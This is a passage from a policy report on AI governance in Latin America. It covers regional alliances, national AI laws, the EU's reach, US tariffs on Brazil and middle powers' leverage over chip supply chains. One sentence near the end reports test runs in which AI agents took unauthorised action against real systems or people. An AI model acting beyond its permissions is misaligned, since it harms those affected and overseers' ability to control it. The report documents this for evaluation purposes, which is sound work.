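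Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes three kinds of cooperation. Members of the alliance will connect their data in a federated system where each country decides what to share and on what terms. They will work on language models that handle Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages better, building on projects such as Chile's Latam-GPT, Brazil's SoberanIA and Spain's ALIA. They will also try to match researchers and agencies that need computing power with existing machines, without having to build a new regional facility.

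Each government still has to decide whether to join the alliance. Members can make voluntary contributions of money or other resources, up to €500,000 a year. If that limit is per country and all twenty paid it, the alliance would have €10 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Brazil alone plans to spend on AI. The alliance could improve how AI works in the region's languages, but it places no requirements on the companies that build frontier models.

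Even so, two governments would not accept it. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) describes the result as a broad consensus, not unanimity. Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reports that at the leaders' summit two days later, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, dissociated his country from the AI agreements and also from texts on academic mobility and care work.

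The other governments went ahead anyway. The previous Ibero-American summit, in Cuenca, Ecuador, in 2024, had ended in deadlock, but in Madrid the countries revived their joint agreements and recorded reservations from Argentina and others, according to Martin in *Alianzas en IA, emergencias y educación*. Because states could opt out, the others could still agree. Similarly, in April 2025, Argentina, Paraguay and Nicaragua rejected a declaration at CELAC, a forum of all 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, but the other 30 supported it.

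### What each government has done

Among Latin American states, Brazil has the most influence outside the region and perhaps the least need for a regional bloc. As host of the G20 in November 2024, it secured a leaders' declaration that covered AI's effects on work and the digital divide. In July 2025 it chaired the BRICS group of large emerging economies, whose leaders issued a statement calling for AI governance centred on the UN. Brazil is the only full BRICS member from Latin America, so it did not have to agree on the text with any of its neighbours first.

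**Argentina** has moved furthest towards Washington. In 2023 Milei turned down an invitation to join BRICS, and in 2024 he dissociated Argentina from the UN's Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact. He wants to attract AI companies with light regulation and cheap energy, and in October 2025 OpenAI and a local energy company announced plans for a data centre project worth up to $25 billion. But Argentina did not join the United States and Paraguay in voting against the appointment of the UN Scientific Panel's members in February 2026.

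Mexico usually supports UN rules, including on autonomous weapons, but it sends more than 80% of its exports to the United States and has good reason to avoid a dispute over American technology. It still voted in November 2026 for Russia's draft on AI governance, which the United States opposed. Paraguay also opposed it, so the region split even though the draft required almost nothing.

**Chile** has been among the most consistent participants. It hosted the first regional ministerial meeting, supported the declarations at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and leads Latam-GPT. **Uruguay** hosted the second meeting, spoke for the G77 in 2026 and was the first Latin American country to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention. **Colombia** hosted the Cartagena meeting and, under President Gustavo Petro, joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in May 2025.

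Costa Rica and El Salvador have leading roles at the UN and close technological ties to the United States. In 2023 Costa Rica issued a decree that in effect kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks. El Salvador joined Pax Silica and agreed in December 2025 to bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, into its public schools. Both countries have led UN talks that Washington dislikes despite these ties, but El Salvador might find it hard to support a strict rule on American developers.

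**Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela** may differ in their positions on AI, some of which are better documented than others, although the three are often grouped together. Cuba and Nicaragua took similar positions in the UN's cyber talks. Cuba joined the regional discussions on AI ethics in Cartagena, but Nicaragua and Venezuela were absent. Venezuela's foreign policy has been in flux since January 2026, when Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro.

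### Elections since 2025

Several governments have moved to the right since late 2025. Rodrigo Paz took office in Bolivia in November 2025, Nasry Asfura in Honduras in January 2026 and José Antonio Kast in Chile in March. Yet only Paraguay followed Argentina out of the Madrid agreement, which suggests that ideology alone does not decide AI policy. The alliance requires little of its members, which probably helped keep the others in. At the same summit, Argentina and three other countries did not support a more openly political text rejecting "coercion" in the region.

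Changes of president have had little visible effect in some of the most active countries. Uruguay moved to the left in March 2025 and still signed the European convention, which it had helped negotiate under the previous government. In Costa Rica, Laura Fernández, from the same political movement as her predecessor, took office in May 2026, and two months later the country's technology minister proposed common incident reports in Geneva. It is too soon to know how Petro's departure in August will affect Colombia's AI diplomacy.

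Brazil's election mattered most. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79% of the valid votes to Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21% (Xinhua, *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede*, 2026). A switch by fewer than 2% of voters would have given Brazil a president much closer to Trump. Bolsonaro asked for the result to be annulled (PBS News, *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, 2026).

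Lula's victory makes it likely that Brazil will keep asking for AI rules at the UN. In his victory speech he called for stronger digital regulation and said Brazil was nobody's backyard. But he will have to work with a conservative Congress. Any plan for regional cooperation that depends on Brazil also has to allow for another close election in 2030.

### Who joined what

The region's governments belong to overlapping groups, and no important AI grouping outside the UN includes all of them.

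| Agreement or group | Latin American involvement | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it; Uruguay has signed | Binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once ratified |
| OECD AI principles | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru, among others | Voluntary principles |
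| US-led chip and supply-chain groups | El Salvador in Pax Silica; Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama in earlier partnerships on chips | Cooperation on supply chains |
| BRICS statement on AI governance, 2025 | Brazil, as chair | Political support for a central UN role |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Lula has acknowledged the proposal but says it cannot replace the UN | Cooperation, especially on building capacity |
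| Ibero-American AI alliance | Supported by all the Latin American members of the Ibero-American group except Argentina and Paraguay | Voluntary contributions and shared projects |

Lula's Brazil and Milei's Argentina both subscribe to the OECD AI principles, which their countries adopted in 2019 under earlier presidents. This suggests that governments that disagree about almost everything else can still share a basic vocabulary on AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they would enforce a rule together.

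Joining one group could also limit which others a country can join. If US officials acted on their idea of treating Pax Silica as incompatible with competing initiatives, El Salvador might have to choose between the US-led group and a regional scheme that they saw as a competitor. Brazil, which has not built its AI policy around Pax Silica, would not face the same choice.

### Why they divide

One obstacle to joint action is that countries in the region depend on both the United States and China, in different proportions. American companies supply most of the region's commercial cloud services and the best-known AI models, while Chinese companies supply much of its telecoms equipment. Stimson Center's *Accountability in Cyberspace*, which is about cyber security, cites a 2022 count of at least 36 facilities in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela belonging to Huawei, ZTE and three Chinese telecoms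 operators. Governments try to benefit from both relationships, and a common position on AI could force some of them to put one at risk.

Dependence on the United States or China can affect a negotiation even if nobody makes a threat. A government that keeps its records on an American cloud service has to consider what would happen if the company left or Washington retaliated. A neighbouring government may worry more about losing Chinese investment. Both can support human rights in AI, but a rule that names a supplier, or clearly affects one superpower more than the other, will divide them.

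Few officials have the time or training to work out a shared position. The Stimson Center says cyber policy in the region is often made by a small group of officials or one government agency, and gets little attention from presidents, who are busy with inflation, crime and the climate. AI policy probably has the same problem, since many of the same people work on both. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat who covers AI, cyber security and several other subjects, and no one who can review a draft on model testing overnight.

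A serious incident can change a government's priorities. In 2022 the Russia-based criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's ministries with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The government declared a state of emergency, received more help from abroad and published its first national cyber security strategy. Costa Rica also became the second country in the region to set out its view of how international law applies in cyberspace. A comparable AI incident that harmed several countries at once might do more for cooperation than another declaration.

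Latin American foreign policy also depends heavily on presidents. A new president can change a country's position in a single speech, as Milei has done, and personal disputes between leaders can disrupt negotiations that their officials had nearly finished. No regional institution can hold countries to a common position after an election. Stimson Center (2025), in a review of the 2025 General Assembly, found that most Latin American leaders still supported multilateral cooperation, with Argentina as the main exception, but wrote that the region had "tried, and failed" to build a successful bloc.

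Latin American states can support the UN without acting as a bloc. They have sponsored resolutions on autonomous weapons out of proportion to the region's size, and in the cyber talks a handful of their delegations spoke far more often than most others. Each state could do this without first agreeing on a position with the rest. Governments that are heard on their own have less reason to accept a group's compromises.

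### What experts in the region expect

In July 2026, the Geneva Graduate Institute published *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, in which Ebner, Jamal and colleagues study how informal diplomacy might reduce these risks. They surveyed 17 experts, including diplomats, technical specialists and officials, and interviewed others. Their main case was Latin America, with a focus on Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay, and they compared it with the African Union.

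The experts thought cooperation in the near future was most feasible on building capacity, reporting incidents and agreeing on categories of risk, and least feasible on sharing advanced model details or access to computing power. This is because two governments can use the same definition of an AI incident without revealing a company's secrets or giving up a scarce resource. These answers came from the whole sample, not only from Latin Americans.

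The Latin American respondents were pessimistic about their own region. Nearly 78% said the lack of a regional framework was a constraint, and almost 56% gave the chance of meaningful convergence on AI standards within two or three years a score of two out of five. These percentages fit a group of only nine people, in which seven gave the first answer and five the second. That is too few to measure opinion in the region, but the interviews help explain the pessimism.

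Interviewees mainly favored either CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, or the trade bloc Mercosur to lead regional cooperation. CEPAL covers the whole region but cannot make rules for its members. Mercosur has more economic weight, but Mexico, Chile, Colombia and the Central American countries are not full members. Interviewees also mentioned the Organization of American States, which ideological disputes and a shortage of money hinder, and described the ministerial process that began in Santiago as the most developed in practice. One interviewee doubted that regional regulation would happen and preferred to leave the work to the UN.

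Another interviewee saw the absence of a strong framework as useful flexibility. It may help a country such as Uruguay, which can join a European convention without waiting for Argentina. It helps less in dealing with frontier developers, because a company can more easily ignore one small market than several that make the same request. Ebner and colleagues report a concern that none of the region's trade groups is big enough to copy the EU's AI Act.

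The interviews also suggest that incident categories for frontier safety would probably win more support in the region if they started from threats governments already worry about rather than from superintelligence. Respondents named critical infrastructure, organised crime and disinformation as urgent cross-border problems. Interviewees mentioned armed groups using AI, and one thought that people underrated the risk of AI helping criminals create new illicit drugs. A ministry with no policy on loss of control may still want to know quickly if a new model makes it much easier to attack a power grid or design a dangerous chemical.

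Ebner and colleagues recommend starting with non-binding texts and giving researchers and civil society a larger role, because the experts trusted these groups more than they trusted companies. This is sensible, but the region already has several non-binding texts. Another one would add little unless it gave somebody a specific job, such as collecting reports or checking whether members had used the agreed categories.

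### How Europe and Africa speak as groups

Latin America has no common AI law, and its UN regional group mostly distributes seats and candidacies instead of negotiating shared policy positions. By contrast, the EU's 27 members coordinate their positions and often have a single representative speak for them at the UN. They also share an AI law, so a joint statement can draw on duties that companies already have to follow in all 27 countries.

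The African Union is the fairer comparison, since its members also depend on foreign technology and differ widely in wealth and politics. In 2024 it agreed a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace and then, in July, adopted a continental AI strategy. Latin America has no equivalent of either. The strategy is not binding, and many members lack the money to carry it out, but African diplomats at the United Nations can still start from an agreed text. Latin American diplomats first have to find out what their neighbours think.

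Some smaller groups in Latin America and the Caribbean do speak jointly, though this does not guarantee success. The 15 members of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, often make joint statements at the UN. This suggests that a smaller group that regularly consults could develop an AI position before all 33 countries in the region did. Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay would be obvious members, but they would need Brazil or Mexico to join for an AI developer to take much notice.

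### A joint act that would count

A shared purchasing rule would be good evidence that Latin American governments can act together on frontier AI. They could agree that no ministry will buy a service built on a frontier model unless the model's developer promises to report serious incidents that might affect the region. Governments could write the rule into their own contracts without a treaty or a common AI law. It would also depend less on domestic AI bills, many of which are still before legislatures.

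Reports of AI incidents could go to CSIRTAmericas, a network under the Organization of American States that already connects national cyber emergency teams from more than 20 countries. These teams know how to pass on warnings quickly and keep sensitive details private, but they would need training to judge an AI incident. Governments have repeatedly said they want this kind of capacity building.

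To show that Latin American states act together on AI, the rule would have to affect purchases or reporting after they signed it. For example, several governments might buy from someone else when a developer refused the reporting clause, or a developer might send Brasília and Mexico City a report that no law required. The rule would also need to survive a change of president in at least one large member. Argentina's participation would be strong evidence of a regional bloc, because its government has so often refused to join. If Brazil, Mexico and a few others went ahead without Argentina, they would have only a coalition, but a developer that wanted their contracts would have much the same reason to comply.

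## Can national law outside the United States and China bind frontier developers?

A country with no frontier developers can't inspect their offices or stop a training run, but it can decide what they may sell on its territory. People who want middle powers to regulate frontier AI rely heavily on this control over market access. The European Union's AI Act uses it to impose enforceable duties on American companies. Hardly any other government has done so yet, and it is unclear how often the threat of losing a market would make a developer change its model and not just its paperwork.

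### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues searched the statutes, official gazettes and government guidance of their twenty jurisdictions, and coded what governments had published by 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a serious incident or the disruption of a whole sector
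- evaluating models and checking claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Eleven jurisdictions had provisions in all four areas, but only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of those and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none.

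Even binding provisions rarely apply to the companies that build models. Britain has twelve such provisions, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a provider of general-purpose AI. Only three incident-reporting provisions in the sample bind a provider, and all three are EU law. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use of AI and 24 a capability, and none sets a capability level at which the ban takes effect.

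Governments ask for a lot of testing. Schwab and colleagues count 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but 90 of them let companies or agencies assess themselves, and only six are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

The study concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. South Korea may be an exception, because the study's detailed findings list Article 30 of its 2025 AI law among the binding evaluation provisions that apply to whoever built the model. South Korea also requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. At most two of the twenty jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, can therefore legally make a developer test its model.

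The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would probably be subject to the EU's stricter duties but would fall below South Korea's threshold.

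The 22% figure is easy to overinterpret. The researchers recorded one provision per section of a document, so a government that publishes long guidance lowers the share without weakening any law. One EU article backed by fines probably matters more than dozens of recommendations. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results don't describe middle powers in general, and they based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They left out defence, court rulings and duties to report near misses. Language models helped extract about four fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one.

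A more serious limit is that they studied texts and not compliance. Japan has no binding AI law, but an expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about using AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. A developer might therefore respond to a regulator with no formal power over it, although neither example involves a frontier model's safety.

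### Brazil, Chile and Peru

Brazil has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, even though its main AI bill has not passed. The provisions come from criminal law, the electoral court and the council that governs the judiciary. The judicial council's 2025 resolution requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts, and it requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. A 2026 electoral resolution covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither resolution puts a duty on the company that trained the model.

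Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would bind frontier developers. Under the text that the Senate passed in December 2024, the developer of a general-purpose system would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risks. If the system posed systemic risk, the developer would also have to, among other things, document its tests and the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data, before selling the system. It would have to report serious incidents too, but Article 42 leaves the deadline to sectoral authorities. Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, which is little for a frontier developer, so the power to suspend a system would probably matter more.

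The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). If the deputies change the text, the Senate will have to consider it again.

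Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024. Like the EU's law, it sorts AI systems by risk. Schwab and colleagues find four mandatory evaluation provisions in it, which would bind providers and deployers, along with risk assessment duties and a few absolute bans. The bill defines general-purpose AI by the ability to do a variety of tasks and sets no computing threshold, so it would not single out frontier models. It is less clear whether developers would have to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues list no such duty in their findings on Chile, but in their discussion they group the bill with others that have one.

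Pomares wrote in *AI Governance in Latin America* in 2025 that the Chilean bill could become law by the end of that year, but it was still in committee at the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues they expected it to go no further in its present form. One said the government's revised text followed the EU's law closely and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at hearings. President Kast's administration has not supported moving the bill forward.

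Peru was the first country in the region to pass an AI law, which Pomares calls minimalist. Of Schwab and colleagues' four areas, Peru has rules in only one, prohibitions, and those are in a criminal statute. It does not define general-purpose AI and has no provisions on evaluating it. Peru may be able to prosecute someone who commits a crime with AI, but the model's developer has no duty to test it first.

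### When a local rule changes a product everywhere

A developer that faces a new rule in one country can leave that market, make a separate version for it, or change the product everywhere. Its choice depends on how much it earns there and how much it would cost to comply or to maintain two versions.

Suppose a rule requires a change to the model itself, such as retraining it so that it can't help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the change costs $200 million a year and that keeping the original model for other markets costs another $300 million. The developer could avoid the second cost by selling only the changed model, but it would lose some customers elsewhere who preferred the original.

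| Who adopts the rule | Profit from those markets | Profit lost elsewhere with one version | Result of leaving | Result with two versions | Result with one version everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | $150m | $500m | 0 | –$350m | –$550m |
| Five countries | $800m | $450m | 0 | +$300m | +$150m |
| Ten countries | $1,500m | $200m | 0 | +$1,000m | +$1,100m |

If one country adopts the rule, the developer leaves that market or keeps offering an older model that the rule does not cover. If five adopt it, the developer stays but makes a second version for them, so people outside the group get no benefit. If ten adopt it, too few customers remain outside the group to justify the cost of a separate model, so the developer changes the product for everyone.

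Pooling markets raises the profit at stake, which gives the developer a reason to comply, and shrinks the group of customers who might want the original model. Only the second effect spreads the rule to countries that never adopted it. A coalition could therefore be big enough to get a safer model for its own members while everyone else still gets the original.

The five countries also have to require the same change. If each required a different one, the developer would have to spend $500 million on each of five extra versions to earn $800 million in total, so it would leave all five countries. Real rules would overlap more than that, but the gap between the EU's and South Korea's thresholds shows how easily they can diverge.

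Suppose instead that the single country asks only for a report on tests the developer already runs, and that the report costs $10 million. The developer still earns $140 million there, so it complies, but it has no reason to alter the model or send the report to anyone else. A country with a small market can impose a reporting duty fairly easily, but the duty is unlikely to change what the model can do. It may still have some effect, because a developer that expects to publish a bad test result has a reason to fix the problem first.

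A national law's reach also depends on whether the developer can limit compliance to one country. A developer can easily filter answers or switch off a feature for local users, as when Grok lost its image-undressing feature after India objected. Securing a model against theft for Brazilian users, however, protects it for everyone, because the same files serve all users. Rules on security or on tests during training are therefore among the most likely to have worldwide effects once a developer accepts them, but they are hard for a foreign regulator to check.

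The calculation leaves out the regulating country's own losses. Brazilian hospitals and software firms would complain if a developer withdrew a leading model, and a developer that expects the government to give in may refuse to comply with a rule it could afford. It may also refuse to comply with a rule that costs little because it fears that other countries will adopt the same rule.

### Do EU rules on general-purpose AI spread?

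The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to shape products and laws in places that had no say in them. The usual example is the GDPR. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data to comply with it, and then saved little by running a separate system with weaker protections for other countries.

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether AI companies will follow EU rules worldwide. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere but supply full documentation in Europe and the bare minimum elsewhere. Two levels of compliance cost little because the model, which is the expensive part, doesn't change. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be costly, so companies that sign the code will tend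 to follow it worldwide.

These views are closer than they look. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may require changing the models themselves, and thinks EU rules could shape them if the EU specifies those changes early enough. Both writers could agree that EU requirements affect what developers do elsewhere when they change the model rather than just its documentation. They still disagree about how much the EU will require developers to change their models.

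The law somewhat favours the sceptics. The most detailed requirements are in the code, which binds only companies that sign it. A company can rely on the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Amendments in 2026 also removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to everyone. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

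The EU AI Act's duties still apply to companies that refuse to sign the code of practice, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, so there is very little evidence of how well enforcement works. Iradukunda also warns that the AI Office has too few resources, and that companies could end up leading the work on how to apply the code.

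If a developer followed the code worldwide, the EU might not be the reason. Several of the largest companies had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires them. The clearest sign of EU influence would be a company applying a measure found only in the code to users in Brazil as well as France.

EU rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. Pomares sees the AI Act's influence in many Latin American bills, including Brazil's, but doubts that the region can simply adopt it. Latin American countries mostly use and adapt AI rather than build the underlying models, and they lack the EU's dense network of institutions. Companies in the region have also resisted the European approach, often arguing that it would hold back innovation.

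Schwab and colleagues find that other jurisdictions have adopted the EU's category of high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or policing, much more than its separate category for general-purpose models. This matters for frontier safety because a country can have a law that resembles the EU's but places no obligations on the company that trained the model.

Governments can benefit from enforcement of the EU's AI Act without copying it. According to experts consulted for the study, Switzerland has few AI rules of its own because it relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Iradukunda suggests a more active approach, in which a country records serious incidents under the categories in the EU's code and shares them with the AI Office. The Office can then demand information, test the model, or restrict its sale in the EU. For Chile or Uruguay, this would be much cheaper than building an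 enforcement agency, though officials in Brussels would decide which cases to pursue.

### The American tariffs on Brazil

US trade policy offers some support for Leicht's warning that Washington would retaliate against foreign rules. In July 2025, at President Trump's direction, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against practices the office finds unreasonable. The announcement, USTR (2025), refers to "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies". It also lists complaints about ethanol, deforestation, corruption, intellectual property and Brazil's own tariffs.

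This was separate from the 50% tariff that the Trump administration imposed the same month. The US Supreme Court struck down the 50% tariff in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026). Outlook India's *Why is US threatening Brazil with 25% tariffs* describes the 50% tariff as retaliation for the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. It is therefore poor evidence about digital rules, although people often mention the two tariffs together.

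The Office of the United States Trade Representative reached its findings in the investigation on 1 June 2026. On digital trade, it objected to Brazilian orders for American social media platforms to remove content, and to the government's preferential treatment of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders*. It made no finding for the time being on two other digital matters, the Brazilian Supreme Court's June 2025 platform ruling and limits on sending personal data abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). Neither account mentions the AI bill.

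Brazil asked the United States not to act unilaterally (Government of Brazil (2026)). After reading more than 360 written comments and hearing 77 witnesses (USTR (2026)), American officials imposed a 25% tariff, which took effect on 22 July. They exempted many important goods, including coffee and beef, for which American shoppers would have noticed higher prices (Ward (2026), *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products*). In *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil's Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media*, the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the decision as punishment for limiting political misinformation and widening access to banking.

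The case shows that the United States will use tariffs against a large economy partly because of how it regulates American technology companies. It doesn't show how much the digital complaints contributed, since there were five other subjects, or that the United States would do the same over model testing. But a government that objects to orders about social media posts would probably object to an order suspending a frontier model.

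There is also no good evidence that the pressure worked. The AI bill stalled while the investigation was under way, but Brazilian politicians attributed the delay to an unfinished report and the need for a deal with the Senate. The Chamber also kept working on a separate digital markets bill after the tariff took effect. That bill would give the competition authority more power over large platforms and put new duties on the most important ones (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). On 24 November the Chamber postponed the vote again, and the deputy in charge of the bill expected one the following week (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*).

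A tariff changes the country's incentives more than the developer's. In the invented example, one country could not make the developer change its model even if the United States did not retaliate. The developer would change it for ten countries acting together, but the US government could offer one or two of them tariff relief to drop the rule, leaving the others with a smaller market to bargain with. The US government would have less reason to object to a duty to file reports, which is another reason to expect such rules to survive.

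### What has changed developers' conduct

The fastest change in a developer's conduct in 2026 was caused by its own government, when the June export controls led Anthropic to suspend its newest models worldwide. No middle power has done anything comparable, although the US government was trying to control access rather than enforce a testing standard.

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the fines in Brazil's bill, so the law's force probably comes from where developers are based rather than from the size of the fine. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in California, and they can stop selling in a foreign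 market much more easily than they can move.

Lawsuits can also change a product for all its users. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Publicity and pressure from officials probably also contributed. Courts outside the United States can hear such cases too, but obtaining a company's internal documents or collecting damages may be harder there.

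Outside evaluators have influence but no legal power. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release with developers' permission. Schwab and colleagues report complaints that this access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Even so, testing has exposed serious problems. In ten test runs in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

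METR also has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. This may be the most promising arrangement for other middle powers to study, because it pairs people who can test models with an office that can act on the results. Britain, Canada and Japan have testers but lack the legal powers. Brazil, which would still have to find testers, has a bill that would create some of those powers.

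### Evidence that would decide it

The first serious EU enforcement case will be an important test of whether market access can bind a foreign developer. If the AI Office ordered a developer to reduce a risk and the developer changed the model for users everywhere, that would be strong evidence that it can. If the developer made a separate European version, the rule would have worked only locally. If the developer withdrew the model from Europe, or the Commission dropped the case after a tariff threat, even a market of about 450 million people would seem too small to bind foreign developers.

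Without waiting for such a case, researchers could compare how companies treat users in Europe and Brazil, looking at release dates, safety documents and model behaviour. They could also compare companies that signed the EU's code with those that refused, although more careful companies may have been more willing to sign in the first place.

South Korea is a better test than the EU of whether smaller markets can bind frontier developers. It has one national market and a binding law, and it depends on the United States for its defence. If a foreign developer gave Korean officials a test result it had not already produced for California or the EU, that would show that a single middle power can obtain new information. In Brazil, Congress would first have to pass the bill with its duties on developers intact. It would then matter whether the law led a company to change, delay or withhold a model,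 and whether Washington added AI to its complaints about Brazil.

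## Do middle powers hold leverage over computing power?

Rules on selling a model don't apply to one that a company trains and keeps for itself. Control over hardware could still affect that company, because it needs chips to train the model. Middle powers also seem to have much more leverage as hardware suppliers than as markets. Dutch, German, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply products that the leading developers can't get elsewhere quickly, or in a few cases at all.

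That does not yet let their governments decide how anyone trains AI. To do so, a government would have to be able to stop the supply, withstand the response, and know how its customers' customers were using the chips.

### How an AI chip reaches a data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip but usually owns no factory, so it sends the design to a contract chipmaker, or foundry, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and uses ASML's machines to print circuits onto it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the rest. The finished processor goes into a package beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Other companies assemble these packages into servers, and a data centre links thousands of servers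 together.

| Stage | Main location | Share | Rough time to replace | Who could retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | All EUV machines | Ten years or more | United States, China |
| Optics for those machines | Germany | All of ASML's optics | Ten years or more | United States, China |
| Materials and tools | Japan | About 90% of advanced photoresist, about half of silicon wafers | One to five years, depending on the product | United States, China |
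| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 82% | Two to five years | United States, China |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | 72.5% of contract chipmaking, nearly all leading AI chips | Five years or more | China above all, also the United States |
| Design | United States | Most AI chips used outside China | Two to four years for a chip, longer for its software | No middle power controls this stage |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico and others | Mexico is among the largest sources of US server imports | About a year | United States |
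| Data centres | United States, China | About 10% of AI supercomputing power lies elsewhere | One to three years | Developers, by leaving |
| Minerals | Chile, China and others | Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper; China makes nearly all gallium | Months if others sell it, a decade for a new mine | Large buyers |

Nobody has had to replace ASML or TSMC in an emergency, so the replacement times are educated guesses. The shares for Japan and for minerals are long-standing industry estimates, while the figures for fabrication and memory are firmer. TSMC held 72.5% of the global foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), followed by South Korea's Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). TSMC also had little spare capacity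 for advanced chips that quarter, because AI chips kept its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines full (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

On paper, the German government could stop ASML's production of advanced lithography machines as surely as the Dutch government could. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers, but all of the company's optics come from one of them, Germany's Carl Zeiss SMT. If Zeiss could not keep up production, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business", according to a passage from the report quoted by longform.social.

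The stages also differ in how soon an embargo would hurt. Chipmakers keep lithography machines for decades, so stopping the sale of new ones would limit expansion but leave existing factories running. Refusing to service installed machines would hurt sooner, and cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would hurt sooner still, because every new AI chip needs its own.

Embargoes also encourage buyers to find substitutes. Within about two years of Japan's 2019 restrictions, South Korea had replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride that its chipmakers used for etching and cleaning, but it still bought most of its photoresist from Japan. How long a chokepoint lasts apparently depends on the product, even within one country's industry.

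### Washington's hold on Dutch machines

ASML's machines contain American parts, such as the EUV light sources developed by its subsidiary in San Diego. The US Commerce Department also claims authority over some equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes. If the Dutch government withheld machines to pressure American AI companies, Washington could withhold the parts. Neither side could then easily make an EUV machine. This would hurt both, and the prospect of it might deter both.

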